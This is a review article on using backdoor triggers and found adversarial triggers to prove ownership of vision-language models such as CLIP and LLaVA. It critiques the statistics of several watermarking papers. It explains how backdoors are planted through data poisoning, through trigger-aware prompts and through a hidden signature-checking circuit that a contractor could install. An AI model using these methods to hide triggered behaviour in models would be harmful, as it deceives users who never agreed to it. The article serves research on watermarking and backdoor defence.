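# Backdoor Triggers as Ownership Proofs in Vision-Language Models: Verification, Risk and Detection

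## What do an ownership trigger and a backdoor have in common?

A vision-language model processes images and text together. Examples include models that match pictures to captions, models that answer questions about a picture, and robot controllers that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Training such a model takes a lot of money and data, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so owners want to be able to show that someone else's model came from theirs. One common way is to train the model to respond to a certain input with a secret answer that an independently trained model would be very unlikely to give.

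Ownership triggers use a technique from computer security. In 2017, researchers showed that an attacker can train a hidden response into an image classifier and later use it to make the classifier fail on command. The hidden link between input and response is called a backdoor, and the pattern or special input that activates it is called the trigger. An ownership trigger is one whose response is used as evidence that a model was copied from its owner's.

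### How CLIP classifies an image

Much of the work on triggers in vision-language models concerns CLIP, an image-text matching model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained its two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training moved each picture's features closer to those of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the same batch.

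Classification reuses this matching ability. Someone who wants to sort pictures into dogs, cats and cars writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder computes features for each. CLIP then takes the cosine similarity between the image features and each set of text features (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way). A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

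$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t_i$ the description of class $i$, $K$ the number of classes, and $f$ and $g$ the image and text encoders. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns in training, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the class probabilities. Radford and colleagues kept it at or above 0.01. At that value, if a picture has similarity 0.28 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat", CLIP favours dog over cat by about 20 to 1, because $e^{0.03/0.01}\approx 20$. A trigger therefore only has to turn the image features enough to change the similarities by a few hundredths, and the dog can still look nothing like a cat.

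The wording of the descriptions matters too. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, just by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, stopped looking for good words and let training find the context. They put a row of learned vectors in front of the class name,

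$$t_i=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_M[\text{CLASS}_i],$$

and adjusted those vectors on a few labelled pictures while both encoders stayed frozen. This row of vectors is a soft prompt. Each vector has the size of a word embedding but need not correspond to any word. With 16 shared vectors of 512 numbers each, the whole adaptation comes to 8,192 numbers, and with 16 labelled pictures per class it beat hand-written prompts by around 15% on average over 11 datasets. The definition has held up: *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) starts from the same matrix of vectors, again as the only thing to be trained, and factorises it.

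A soft prompt is a small, separate and useful file, so people can steal it, and its maker may want to watermark it. *SWAP* (2025) describes watermarks that sit entirely inside a CLIP soft prompt. An attacker can also hide a backdoor there. In *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a small network computes a "trigger-aware" prompt from the input image, so a trigger in the image shifts the text features as well as the image features.

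### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and a response chosen in advance, in a model that otherwise behaves normally. In the standard method, the attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training pictures, changes their labels to the class she wants, and mixes them back in with the untouched ones. Ordinary training then teaches the model the link, because the loss falls when the model matches the labels on both kinds of picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which a small square in the corner of handwritten digits produced the attacker's label more than 99% of the time, without reducing accuracy on ordinary digits.

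Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure the result. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it should be close to that of an unmodified model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the chosen response. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) rightly excludes pictures of the target class from the attack success rate. If the target is "cat", a triggered picture of a cat that is classified as "cat" doesn't show whether the trigger had any effect.

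High accuracy on clean inputs also explains why ordinary testing misses backdoors. A buyer who tests a model on her own pictures will almost certainly never present the trigger.

### From backdoor to watermark

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the defect to use. Neural networks have more parameters than their task requires, which leaves room for memorising odd associations, and an owner can fill that room as easily as an attacker can. They defined a backdoor as a set $T$ of trigger inputs together with a wrong label $T_L(x)$ for each. Writing $c(x)$ for the correct label and $\hat M$ for the altered model, they required that

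$$\Pr_{x\notin T}\big[\hat M(x)\neq c(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\in T}\big[\hat M(x)\neq T_L(x)\big]\le\varepsilon ,$$

where the first probability runs over ordinary inputs that have a correct label. In words, the model is rarely wrong on normal inputs and rarely fails to give the planted answer on trigger inputs. Nothing in the definition mentions harm.

The experiment used 100 abstract images, each given a randomly chosen class, so a swirl of colour might be labelled "automobile". Each image was a separate trigger, with no shared patch or target class. Every training batch included two of these images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the watermarked models gave the planted label for all 100 images, while an unmarked model matched 7.0% of them, roughly what guessing would give. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 93.42% without the watermark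 and 93.81% for a model trained with it from the start. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the unmarked model matched 1.0% of the planted labels, and the watermark lowered accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

The scheme has three algorithms. KeyGen picks the trigger images and labels and produces a cryptographic commitment to them, which hides them from others and prevents the owner from changing them later. Mark trains the backdoor into the model. Verify opens the commitment, checks that the planted labels are wrong, and counts how many of them the suspect model reproduces. The commitment has to be public before the test. Otherwise anyone could run strange images through a finished model, write down the answers and present the list as a key.

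Later definitions often come down to two operations, embedding and verification, a pair that *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019) traces to older watermarks for pictures and music. For a model $M$, a secret key $k$ and a suspect model $S$, they have the form

$$\text{Embed}(M,k)\to\hat M,\qquad \text{Verify}(S,k)\to\{0,1\}.$$

In backdoor watermarking, the key is the trigger together with its response. *SoK* (2021), a study of watermarks for image classifiers, also adds to Embed a message of one or more bits, which the owner extracts from the suspect model and compares with the original. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines Embed for a dataset, and the owner follows the same steps as an attacker: stamping a trigger on a fraction of the pictures and relabeling them before publication, so that any model trained on the data learns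 the backdoor.

Verify needs a threshold, because a stolen copy may have lost some of its trigger responses and an unrelated model will produce a few by chance. There is no agreed threshold. For watermarks that carry a string of bits, *NWaaS* (2025) collects thresholds from earlier papers that range from 61% to 85% of bits correct.

A small example shows what a threshold buys. Take a model with ten classes and an owner with twenty trigger images, all of which should come out as one target class. Suppose that an innocent model, one that was developed independently, hits the target with chance 0.1 on each image. On average it scores two hits. The probability of ten or more is

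$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{20-k}\approx 7\times10^{-6},$$

or about 7 in a million. A threshold of five hits would be reckless by comparison, since about 4% of innocent models would reach it. Ten hits isn't too strict for real copies either. A stolen model that still gives the planted response 80% of the time falls short in only about 6 tests out of 10,000.

This calculation assumes that errors are random and independent across images. Adi and colleagues use a similar binomial model to decide how many trigger images an owner needs, which is reasonable for unrelated abstract images with random labels. But if twenty similar-looking triggers all share a target, an innocent model that outputs that target for one may well output it for most of them, and the 7 in a million figure no longer applies.

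### Implanted triggers, found triggers and access to the suspect

The triggers described so far are implanted, meaning that someone trained the model to respond to them. An owner can also leave the model unchanged and search for an input that it already responds to distinctively. Such a found trigger is often called a fingerprint. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) lists TRAP as an example. This method for language models optimises a string of characters at the end of a prompt until the model gives an answer chosen in advance.

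An attacker can also compute a pattern, called a universal adversarial patch, that fools a clean classifier on almost any picture. Gao and colleagues call this a "ghost" backdoor because the effect resembles that of a planted backdoor, although nobody planted anything. They name two differences. Someone implanting a trigger can choose any pattern, whereas the pattern of a patch depends on the model. Implanted triggers also usually succeed far more often, especially when the classifier has to output one particular class.

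For an owner, the choice often depends on timing. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that nobody can add a watermark to a model that has already been released or leaked. A found trigger still works on such a model, and because it leaves the weights unchanged, there is no implant for an inspector to discover.

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that one paper calls trained-in trigger responses "instructional fingerprinting" while another calls the same kind of mechanism "backdoor watermarking". They reserve "watermark" for a deliberately embedded signal and "fingerprint" for a characteristic the model has anyway. This matches the distinction between implanted and found triggers.

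Ownership checks also differ in how much of the suspect model the owner can see. In a white-box check she can read its parameters or internal features, while in a black-box check she can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box access is more likely when the suspect model runs behind a paid service. *ArmSSL* (2026) observes that most black-box watermarks rely on backdoors. The terms describe access to the suspect model at the time of the test, as *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) makes explicit. An owner who uses the internals of her own model to compute a found trigger, then tests the suspect only through queries, is therefore still running a black-box check.

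The test an owner can run with black-box access depends on what the service returns. If it returns probabilities, Li and colleagues compare the target-class probabilities of triggered and ordinary pictures. They use a different statistical test if it returns only a label.

### Attacker and owner side by side

| | Attacker's backdoor | Implanted ownership trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The attacker hides the trigger and the fact that a backdoor exists | The owner hides the trigger; thieves may know that some watermark exists |
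| Trigger | A pattern or special input, often one that must escape notice | A pattern or special input, chosen freely and reusable in later tests |
| Response | Fixed in advance, useful to the attacker | Fixed in advance, improbable in anyone else's model |
| Consent | The model's user never agreed | The model's owner ordered it |
| Disclosure | None intended | To a judge or auditor when a dispute arises |

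*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses the same device for both a backdoor attack and an ownership watermark. A circuit running beside an image classifier checks each picture for a hidden message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. In the attack, a contractor hired to train a model installs the circuit, and the client sees nothing wrong when she measures accuracy on her own held-out pictures. To watermark a model, its owner installs the circuit, signs a set of deliberately mislabelled trigger images and gives them to an auditor.

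Their circuit is wired in rather than learned, but learned backdoors overlap with ownership triggers just as completely. Adi and colleagues proved that any backdooring method that is hard enough to undo, combined with a commitment scheme, yields a watermark. Their Mark step simply runs the backdooring algorithm.

In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two more sharply. They say a watermarker designs triggers freely and controls the training, whereas a backdoor attacker must keep the trigger invisible and in practical scenarios has no access to the training. This fits an attacker who slips poisoned pictures into a public dataset, but not a hired contractor, who in Guo and colleagues' "full control" scenario picks the data, the labels and the loss function.

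A stronger difference is that Mei and colleagues also require a watermark to be unique, meaning that the trigger must work on the owner's model and its copies but not on any independently trained model. An attacker loses nothing if her trigger also happens to work on an unrelated model, but an owner whose trigger does so would be falsely claiming a model that somebody else developed.

Consent and disclosure are the clearest differences in the table, but they leave no trace in the weights. An inspector who finds a trigger in a delivered model would need an outside record to tell whose it is and whether anyone authorised it. A commitment published before release could be that record, but Li and colleagues report that owners of public datasets rarely use timestamps, because of the cost and trouble.

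## How does a trigger prove ownership of an image-text matching model?

Many owners of CLIP-type models sell access to them but keep the model files private. A customer sends a picture or a sentence, gets back its features, called embeddings, and uses them to build a search engine or classifier. A thief without the model file can still send in a few million pictures and captions, store the embeddings, and train her own model to output the same ones. This attack, called model extraction, costs far less than training from scratch.

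The trigger sets in the previous section made a model return a planted label, but an embedding service doesn't return labels. Its owner needs a trigger response that can be measured in the distances between embeddings, such as a picture and an unrelated sentence whose embeddings are unusually close. The response must also transfer to a copy trained only on the service's outputs.

### A secret rotation

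Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service*, did this with a matrix. Their method, VLPMarker, multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix $W$ just before the service sends it out. If $W$ is orthogonal, meaning that $W^\top W=I$, the multiplication is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and for any two embeddings $a$ and $b$

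$$(Wa)\cdot(Wb)=a^\top W^\top W\,b=a\cdot b .$$

Cosine similarities therefore stay the same, and CLIP uses nothing else to match or classify, so the customer gets the same search results even though the numbers returned are different. This is why training adjusts only $W$ and does not need to change the model's parameters. It took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

For the triggers, the owner collects 1,024 captioned pictures from the internet, each showing two or three common kinds of object, and shuffles the captions so that they no longer fit. Training then looks for a $W$ that brings the mismatched pairs together,

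$$\min_W \lVert WV-WT\rVert_F ,$$

where the columns of $V$ and $T$ are the image and text embeddings of the trigger pairs. After each step, the correction $W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W$, with $\beta=0.01$, pushes the matrix back towards orthogonality.

These two aims conflict. A perfectly orthogonal $W$ preserves every distance, including those within the trigger pairs, so the trigger can only come from the part of $W$ that isn't orthogonal. In effect, the owner rotates the space and then squeezes it a little. Squeezing it more strengthens the trigger but does more damage to ordinary matching.

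The verifier makes two checks, which require the suspect model's embeddings but not access to its internals. In the trigger check, she computes the cosine similarity of each trigger pair in the suspect model and compares the average with that of the original model without $W$. In the rotation check, she multiplies the suspect model's embeddings of ordinary inputs by $W^{-1}$ and compares them with the original model's embeddings of the same inputs. Independently trained models would not be expected to use the same coordinates, so a similarity near 1 is hard to explain without copying.

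On the watermarked service itself, the average similarity of the trigger pairs was 0.39 higher than in the original, and the rotation check gave 1.00. Tang and colleagues then played the thief and trained OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP, on the service's embeddings of 3 million captioned pictures. The trigger difference shrank to 0.116, while the rotation check still gave 0.998. A thief can defeat the rotation check by moving all the numbers in each embedding along by a fixed number of places, because this dimension shift changes no cosine similarity. The trigger check still gave 0.116 afterwards. (An owner who suspects a shift could simply try every possible one, since there are only as many as the embedding has numbers. A secret rotation by the thief would be harder to undo.)

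The paper sets a threshold of 0.4 for the two measures, but it isn't clear whether this applies to each measure or to their mean. If it applies to each, the trigger check narrowly fails even on the watermarked service, which scores 0.3906. If it applies to the mean, the extracted copy passes with 0.56, but nearly all of that comes from the check that a dimension shift disables.

The remaining measure is the p-value, which has a limit of 0.005 and was below $10^{-8}$ for the extracted copy. It comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the similarities of the trigger pairs have a different distribution in the suspect than in the original. But an independent model could easily give mismatched pairs a slightly different average similarity, and with 1,024 pairs even a small difference is significant. The experiment's unmarked baseline doesn't address this, because it compares the original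 model with itself, which always gives a difference of 0 and a p-value of 1.

One of the reported figures also looks wrong. For unit vectors, the squared distance is $2-2\cos$, so if cosine similarity rises by 0.39, squared distance must fall by 0.78. The reported fall is 0.014, which Tang and colleagues cite as a sign that $W$ barely disturbs the space.

### One matrix per client

An owner who gives each customer a different matrix can find out who leaked the model. In a simulation with 1,024 customers, VLPMarker's rotation check identified the right customer every time. *MFL-Owner* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. A central server holds the joint CLIP model and runs a separate embedding service for each client, each with its own matrix $W$.

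All clients share 512 trigger pictures, blurred with random noise, but each client has its own trigger sentence, written by a language model. The client's matrix pulls the 512 pictures towards that sentence. To trace a leak, the server queries the suspect model with every client's trigger set and measures how much closer the pairs are than in the original model. It identifies the client whose set scores highest as the source. Across five clients, an average of 97.11% of the trigger pairs passed the threshold, with p-values below $10^{-306}$. These figures come from the watermarked services themselves, so they don't show how much of the signal an extracted copy would keep.

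The table shows how much each watermark changes normal performance, in percentage points. For MS-COCO and Flickr30k, which test retrieval, the first figure is for finding texts and the second is for finding images. The other datasets test classification. EmbMarker is an older watermark that alters only text embeddings. The last column shows a federated version of VLPMarker without the correction towards orthogonality.

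| Dataset | VLPMarker | EmbMarker | MFL-Owner | No orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 0.0 / −0.2 | −43.2 / −24.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Flickr30k | 0.0 / −0.1 | −12.9 / −26.7 | −3.33 / −0.91 | −88.94 / −57.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | −18.7 | +0.10 | −9.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.1 | −16.6 | −2.81 | −35.38 |
| ImageNet | −0.1 | −12.9 | −0.58 | −29.79 |
| VOC2007 | 0.0 | −42.7 | −2.75 | −19.60 |

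The paper reports MFL-Owner's CIFAR-10 result as a loss of 0.10, but all five clients scored above the original model. Orthogonality matters. EmbMarker does so badly because it moves the text embeddings but not the image embeddings, which breaks the match between them.

These watermarks are vulnerable to changes in the model. Gai and colleagues expect theirs to fade when the clients update the joint model, because each $W$ fits the embeddings of one version. Fine-tuning should have a similar effect on VLPMarker, whose attack experiments covered only extraction and dimension shifts. Because $W$ is applied after the encoders, a thief who obtains the model file can leave it out unless the owner has multiplied it into the encoders' last layer.

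*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a successor that covers only text embeddings, adds the missing control. The service has a secret target vector and five small regions of the embedding space far from that vector. When a customer's text falls into one of these regions, the service adds a little of the target vector to the text's embedding. The verifier checks whether a suspect model places texts from these regions closer to the target than it places other texts. Because both groups go through the same model, a model that gives high similarities for all texts isn't mistaken for a copy.

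Copies trained on unmarked embeddings had p-values above 0.38 on all four text collections, while copies of the watermarked service had p-values below $10^{-10}$. The p-value stayed below 0.002 when the thief paraphrased the training texts, shifted the dimensions or removed a third of them. WET, a secret-matrix watermark for text, failed after the same shift, with p-values above 0.72, and the verifier couldn't apply its matrix to the shortened embeddings. However, when Chen and colleagues rebuilt RegionMarker, which gives different regions different targets, it wrongly identified unmarked models as watermarked on two of the four collections, with p-values below $10^{-10}$.

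Tests of this type can work even when the backdoor is weak. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, found that in image encoders trained without labels, poisoned data often fails to make triggered images fall into the attacker's chosen class, but those images still cluster together in the embedding space. A dataset owner can test for this clustering.

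### Watermarks in a visual prompt

Some sellers offer only a small add-on to a public model, such as a visual prompt. This is a frame of learned pixels that adapts a frozen model to a new task, much as a soft prompt does for text. A 30-pixel-wide frame in a 224-by-224-pixel image has 69,840 parameters, compared with 25 million in a standard ResNet-50 classifier.

Ren, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Copying My Prompt?*, implanted an ordinary backdoor in such a frame. Their method, WVPrompt, poisons the training data with one triggered picture for every ten clean ones, using a small black-and-white block in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Training then adjusts only the frame. The verifier needs only the predicted labels, which is the least access of any scheme here. The three models in the experiments were image classifiers, though, so the results show that a frame can carry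 a trigger but not how well this works with CLIP.

On CIFAR-10, satellite pictures (EuroSAT) and house numbers (SVHN), the watermark reduced accuracy by less than 5% in most cases. The watermark success rate, which is the owner's equivalent of the attack success rate, stayed above 82% after ten rounds of fine-tuning. Zeroing up to 40% of the frame's values made little difference. At 70% to 90%, the watermark weakened, but the prompt's accuracy also fell, leaving the thief with a prompt of little use.

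The statistical test works the opposite way from how it is described. A low p-value is supposed to indicate piracy, but the test checks whether the suspect's labels differ from the owner's, so exact copies have a p-value of 1 and independent prompts have values below $10^{-17}$. Ren and colleagues then treat any value above $10^{-7}$ as piracy. But a high p-value can also mean that there were too few pictures. With 20 pictures instead of 100, all nine independent prompts in their experiment have p-values above $10^{-7}$ and would count as stolen. Counting target labels would be simpler and more convincing, since 82 out of 100 is far more than the ten or so that an unrelated prompt might give with ten classes.

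### Hidden messages in the encoder

Unlike the schemes described so far, which leave the encoders unchanged, *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) changes the image encoder and tests what happens when a thief fine-tunes it. The method assigns a random 32-bit message to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A small writer network inserts the message into the picture's representation about halfway through the encoder, the remaining layers process it, and a small reader network recovers it from the final embedding. Training adjusts the writer, the reader and the encoder's later layers together.

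A picture passes if only a few bits come out wrong. By pure guessing, the chance of at most four errors is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{32}{j}\Big/2^{32}\approx 10^{-5}.$$

After CLIP was fine-tuned to mark out objects, 98.3% of the pictures still passed at this threshold. On DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, between 84.2% and 100% passed after various kinds of fine-tuning, and 49.5% passed after 40% of the weights were removed. None passed on two independent models. However, the verifier has to insert the message into a hidden layer of the suspect model, which no ordinary paid service would allow.

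The 2026 version, *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026), removes this obstacle because the verifier needs only the output embeddings. It puts the message into the input instead, using several noisy versions of each secret picture, and the verifier averages the number of wrong bits over them. The method again fine-tunes the encoder, and the paper reports that the watermark survives fine-tuning and pruning on both CLIP and DINOv2.

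Both papers also derive limits on the error rates. With 1,000 pictures and up to five wrong bits allowed in each, they put the chance that a stolen copy gets fewer than 750 passes at one in a million. But the derivation treats the probability that a single bit is right as the probability that the whole picture passes. If 80% of the bits survive in a stolen copy, a picture has at most five errors only about 36% of the time, so the copy would get about 360 passes and go undetected. The measured pass rates are therefore better evidence than the formula.

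### AGATE and its correcting module

Gao, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *AGATE*, object to mismatched pairs as triggers. A thief who monitors her service could notice a picture and a caption that don't belong together and still get similar embeddings, and block such queries. AGATE's triggers look like normal data. The owner takes an ordinary captioned picture $x$ and adds a patch that pushes the picture's embedding away from its caption:

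$$\tilde x=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot G(z).$$

Here $G$ is a network that generates the patch from random noise $z$, and $m$ marks where the patch goes. In one example, the similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.32 to 0.06.

The owner then trains a separate transform module, a small network that maps embeddings to embeddings of the same size. It is trained to match patched pictures with their captions again while keeping ordinary pairs matched. To check a suspect model, the owner first sends it a patched picture, which should fail to match its caption. She then runs the suspect model's embeddings through her module, which should restore the match. She needs the suspect model's embeddings of both pictures and texts, but no access to the model's internals.

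AGATE's trigger is a found trigger because nobody trains the model to respond to the patch, although the paper calls the method a backdoor watermark. The trigger should therefore not reduce the model's normal performance. The reported losses of 0.1 to 5.7 percentage points on MS-COCO, Flickr30k, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and VOC2007 presumably arose because the tests ran with the module attached.

The security argument is that the owner's module repairs the match only on the owner's model. Gao and colleagues tested this with three versions of CLIP, but they use two different rules for the verdict. Their formula declares a copy if the repaired answer equals the suspect's answer to the unpatched picture. Their results tables declare a copy if the two phases disagree. Applied to the same patched picture and the same module, and assuming that each model gets the unpatched picture right, the rules give:

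| Suspect | Match in phase one | Match in phase two | Verdict by the formula | Verdict by the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | no | yes | copy | copy |
| Second CLIP model | yes | yes | copy | not a copy |
| Third CLIP model | yes | no | not a copy | copy |

Each rule falsely accuses one of the two other models. A stricter rule that demands a failure followed by a success would clear both.

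Even the stricter rule has a deeper problem, because the owner supplies both the triggers and the module. A dishonest claimant could take a model that somebody else developed, compute new patches that make phase one fail, and train a new module on the model's embeddings to make phase two succeed. Computing the patches is easy if the model's weights are public. The module also has ample capacity for this. With embeddings of 512 numbers and a hidden layer of the same width, it would have over half a million weights, and AGATE's strongest repair involved just 16 triggers.

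A successful second phase on an unrelated model therefore shows only that the claimant had access to that model's embeddings, which every paying customer has. The forgery experiments don't test this case, because the simulated forger guesses at the type of noise or borrows a module made for another model, but never trains one on the model she wants to claim. They also leave out fine-tuning, pruning and extraction, so it's unknown whether the patches would still work on a modified copy.

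A published commitment to the patches and module, like the one Adi and colleagues require for trigger images, would help a lot. A claimant could still have fitted them to a model that was already public, so the judge has to compare the date of the commitment with the date of the model's release. Dai and colleagues warn that dataset fingerprints invite false claims because the owner holds no secret key. AGATE has a key, but anyone who can study a model closely enough can make a new key for it.

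RandMark may have a milder form of the same problem, since the owner supplies both the writer and the reader for the test. If a claimant trained these two small networks to work with an encoder that nobody has fine-tuned, a message might still get through. One could check this by freezing somebody else's CLIP model, training only the writer and the reader, and counting how many of the 1,000 pictures pass.

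## How is ownership proved for models that write text or control robots?

A model that answers questions about pictures returns sentences, so its owner can't compare embeddings as the owner of a CLIP service does. Anyone can download many of these models, including LLaVA-1.5 and the Qwen-VL models. In a typical dispute, a company fine-tunes one of them, ignores the licence and sells access to the result. The publisher sees only the suspect model's answers. Because she has already released her own model, she has to rely on a found trigger, which here is a picture that makes the published model and its descendants give an answer that no other model would give.

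### Trigger pictures that survive fine-tuning

A publisher can easily compute such a picture for one fixed model by taking a photograph, picking a question and an unrelated answer, such as "Detecting copyright." and "ICLR Conference.", and adjusting the pixels until the model gives that answer. But the picture rarely works on fine-tuned copies, because its pixels were fitted to the original model's exact weights. In *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets, and the copies gave the chosen answer to only 2% or 3% of these pictures on average.

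Their method, Parameter Learning Attack (PLA), optimises the picture against a model that resists:

$$\min_{x}\max_{\theta}\;-\log f_\theta(a\mid x,q).$$

Here $f_\theta(a\mid x,q)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$ about picture $x$. In each of 1,000 rounds, one small step changes the weights to make the answer less likely, and another changes the pixels to make it more likely. No pixel may change by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels. A picture that still works at the end has worked on many slightly different models, so it may also work on a fine-tuned copy. The altered weights are used only to compute the picture, so the published model does not change.

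With 200 photographs and five question-answer pairs, PLA's watermark success rate averaged 55% on copies fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 52% on copies with all weights fine-tuned. Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains its triggers into the model before release, averaged 21% and 11%, though the comparison is a little unfair because that method was built for text-only models. Five unrelated models, among them Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, never gave the chosen answer, and this matters more to an owner than the 55% average. Even the copy with the lowest rate, which was fully fine-tuned on mathematics problems, gave the chosen answer 36% of the time, which is hard to explain if independent models never give it.

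The success rate depends heavily on the question. After LoRA fine-tuning, "Please stop." with the answer "I'm playing games." worked on 72% of pictures, while "Describe the image." with "I won't tell." worked on 40%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data contains few questions like "Please stop.", so the model's usual response is easier to override.

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Ownership*, add a second objective to the same contest. They call the method dual injection, because it puts the chosen answer $a$ into the picture in two ways:

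$$\min_{x}\max_{\theta}\;-\log f_\theta(a\mid x,q)\;-\;\lambda\,\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(a)\big).$$

The first term is PLA's. In the second, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the image and text encoders of a CLIP-like module, and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the term's weight. This second term pulls the picture's features towards those of the sentence "ICLR Conference." The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes the language model a lot but barely changes how closely pictures and text match. Xia and colleagues checked this on two fine-tuned copies and found that the similarity between trigger pictures and answers had shifted by 0.5% to 9.3%.

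On five LoRA copies of LLaVA-1.5, the watermark success rate ranged from 30% for mathematics to 79% for paintings and averaged 53%. PLA averaged 38% when Xia and colleagues ran it, but Wang and colleagues had reported an average of 53% for PLA on the same five datasets, which would leave no improvement. The two set-ups clearly differ, because simple trigger pictures without a resisting model also had different success rates, 20% in the later paper and 3% in the earlier one. On Qwen2-VL, the gain over PLA was five to seven points. The second term is not enough alone, since the rate fell to between 0% and 4% without the first.

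Four unrelated models again gave no matches. But the pictures, like AGATE's patches, need a dated commitment, because anyone who downloads LLaVA can compute their own set.

### An ordinary answer with a statistical mark

A thief can filter out odd answers, such as a stolen model replying "ICLR Conference." to a question about a photograph. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, built such a filter and then a trigger meant to pass it. Their trigger images lead the model to write a sensible description whose word choice is the evidence of ownership.

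The idea comes from watermarks for machine-written text. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. As the model writes, the owner adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token (a word or part of a word), so that green tokens turn up more often than half the time. Someone with the key can count them. If $g$ of the $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

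$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

A text of 100 tokens with 65 green ones has $z=3$, which an unmarked text would reach only about once in 700 times.

A thief who runs the model herself would never add the bonus. SIF therefore puts the bias into the picture. The owner first lets her own model describe an ordinary photograph with the bonus switched on and keeps the resulting text $\hat y$. Then she adjusts the photograph, within the same limit of 16 brightness levels, until the unchanged model writes in this way without the bonus. She minimises the sum of two losses with equal weights:

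$$\mathcal L_{\text{wm}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{v\in G_t}\tilde p_\theta(v\mid x',q,y_{<t}),\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x',q,\hat y_{<t}).$$

The first loss rewards probability on the green tokens $G_t$. Because $\tilde p_\theta$ includes only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, the picture can't promote words that make no sense there. The second loss keeps the answer close to the stored text, so it stays about the photograph.

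To help the picture work on fine-tuned copies, SIF disturbs the model's internal activations rather than its weights. It computes the direction that would weaken the watermark most, pushes the activations that way by a fixed total length, and optimises the picture under this disturbance. This helps a little, raising the watermark success rate from 26% to 31% on LlavaMix, a public fine-tune of LLaVA-1.5. SIF was already ahead of PLA without this step, so most of its advantage must come from asking for a natural answer.

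The comparison covered quantised copies, whose weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits to save memory, and fully fine-tuned copies. Each entry is the watermark success rate in per cent. Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) has no entry for the downloaded fine-tunes because it needs access to the model before release.

| Change to the model | LLaVA-1.5: IF | PLA | SIF | Qwen2.5-VL: IF | PLA | SIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
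| 4-bit quantisation | 32 | 40 | 49 | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 67 | 79 | 89 | 61 | 94 | 98 |
| Downloaded: LlavaMix / GUI-Actor | – | 0 | 31 | – | 14 | 72 |
| Downloaded: TikZ / ARC-AGI-1 | – | 13 | 37 | – | 79 | 89 |
| Fine-tuned: mathematics | 9 | 37 | 49 | 11 | 24 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned: text in pictures | 14 | 25 | 59 | 15 | 35 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned: everyday scenes | 14 | 29 | 52 | 33 | 61 | 71 |
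| Fine-tuned: paintings | 24 | 49 | 67 | 21 | 32 | 47 |

SIF performs best in every case. The clearest example is LlavaMix, a version of LLaVA-1.5 retrained on 259,000 general conversations about pictures. After this retraining, PLA's forced answers disappeared completely.

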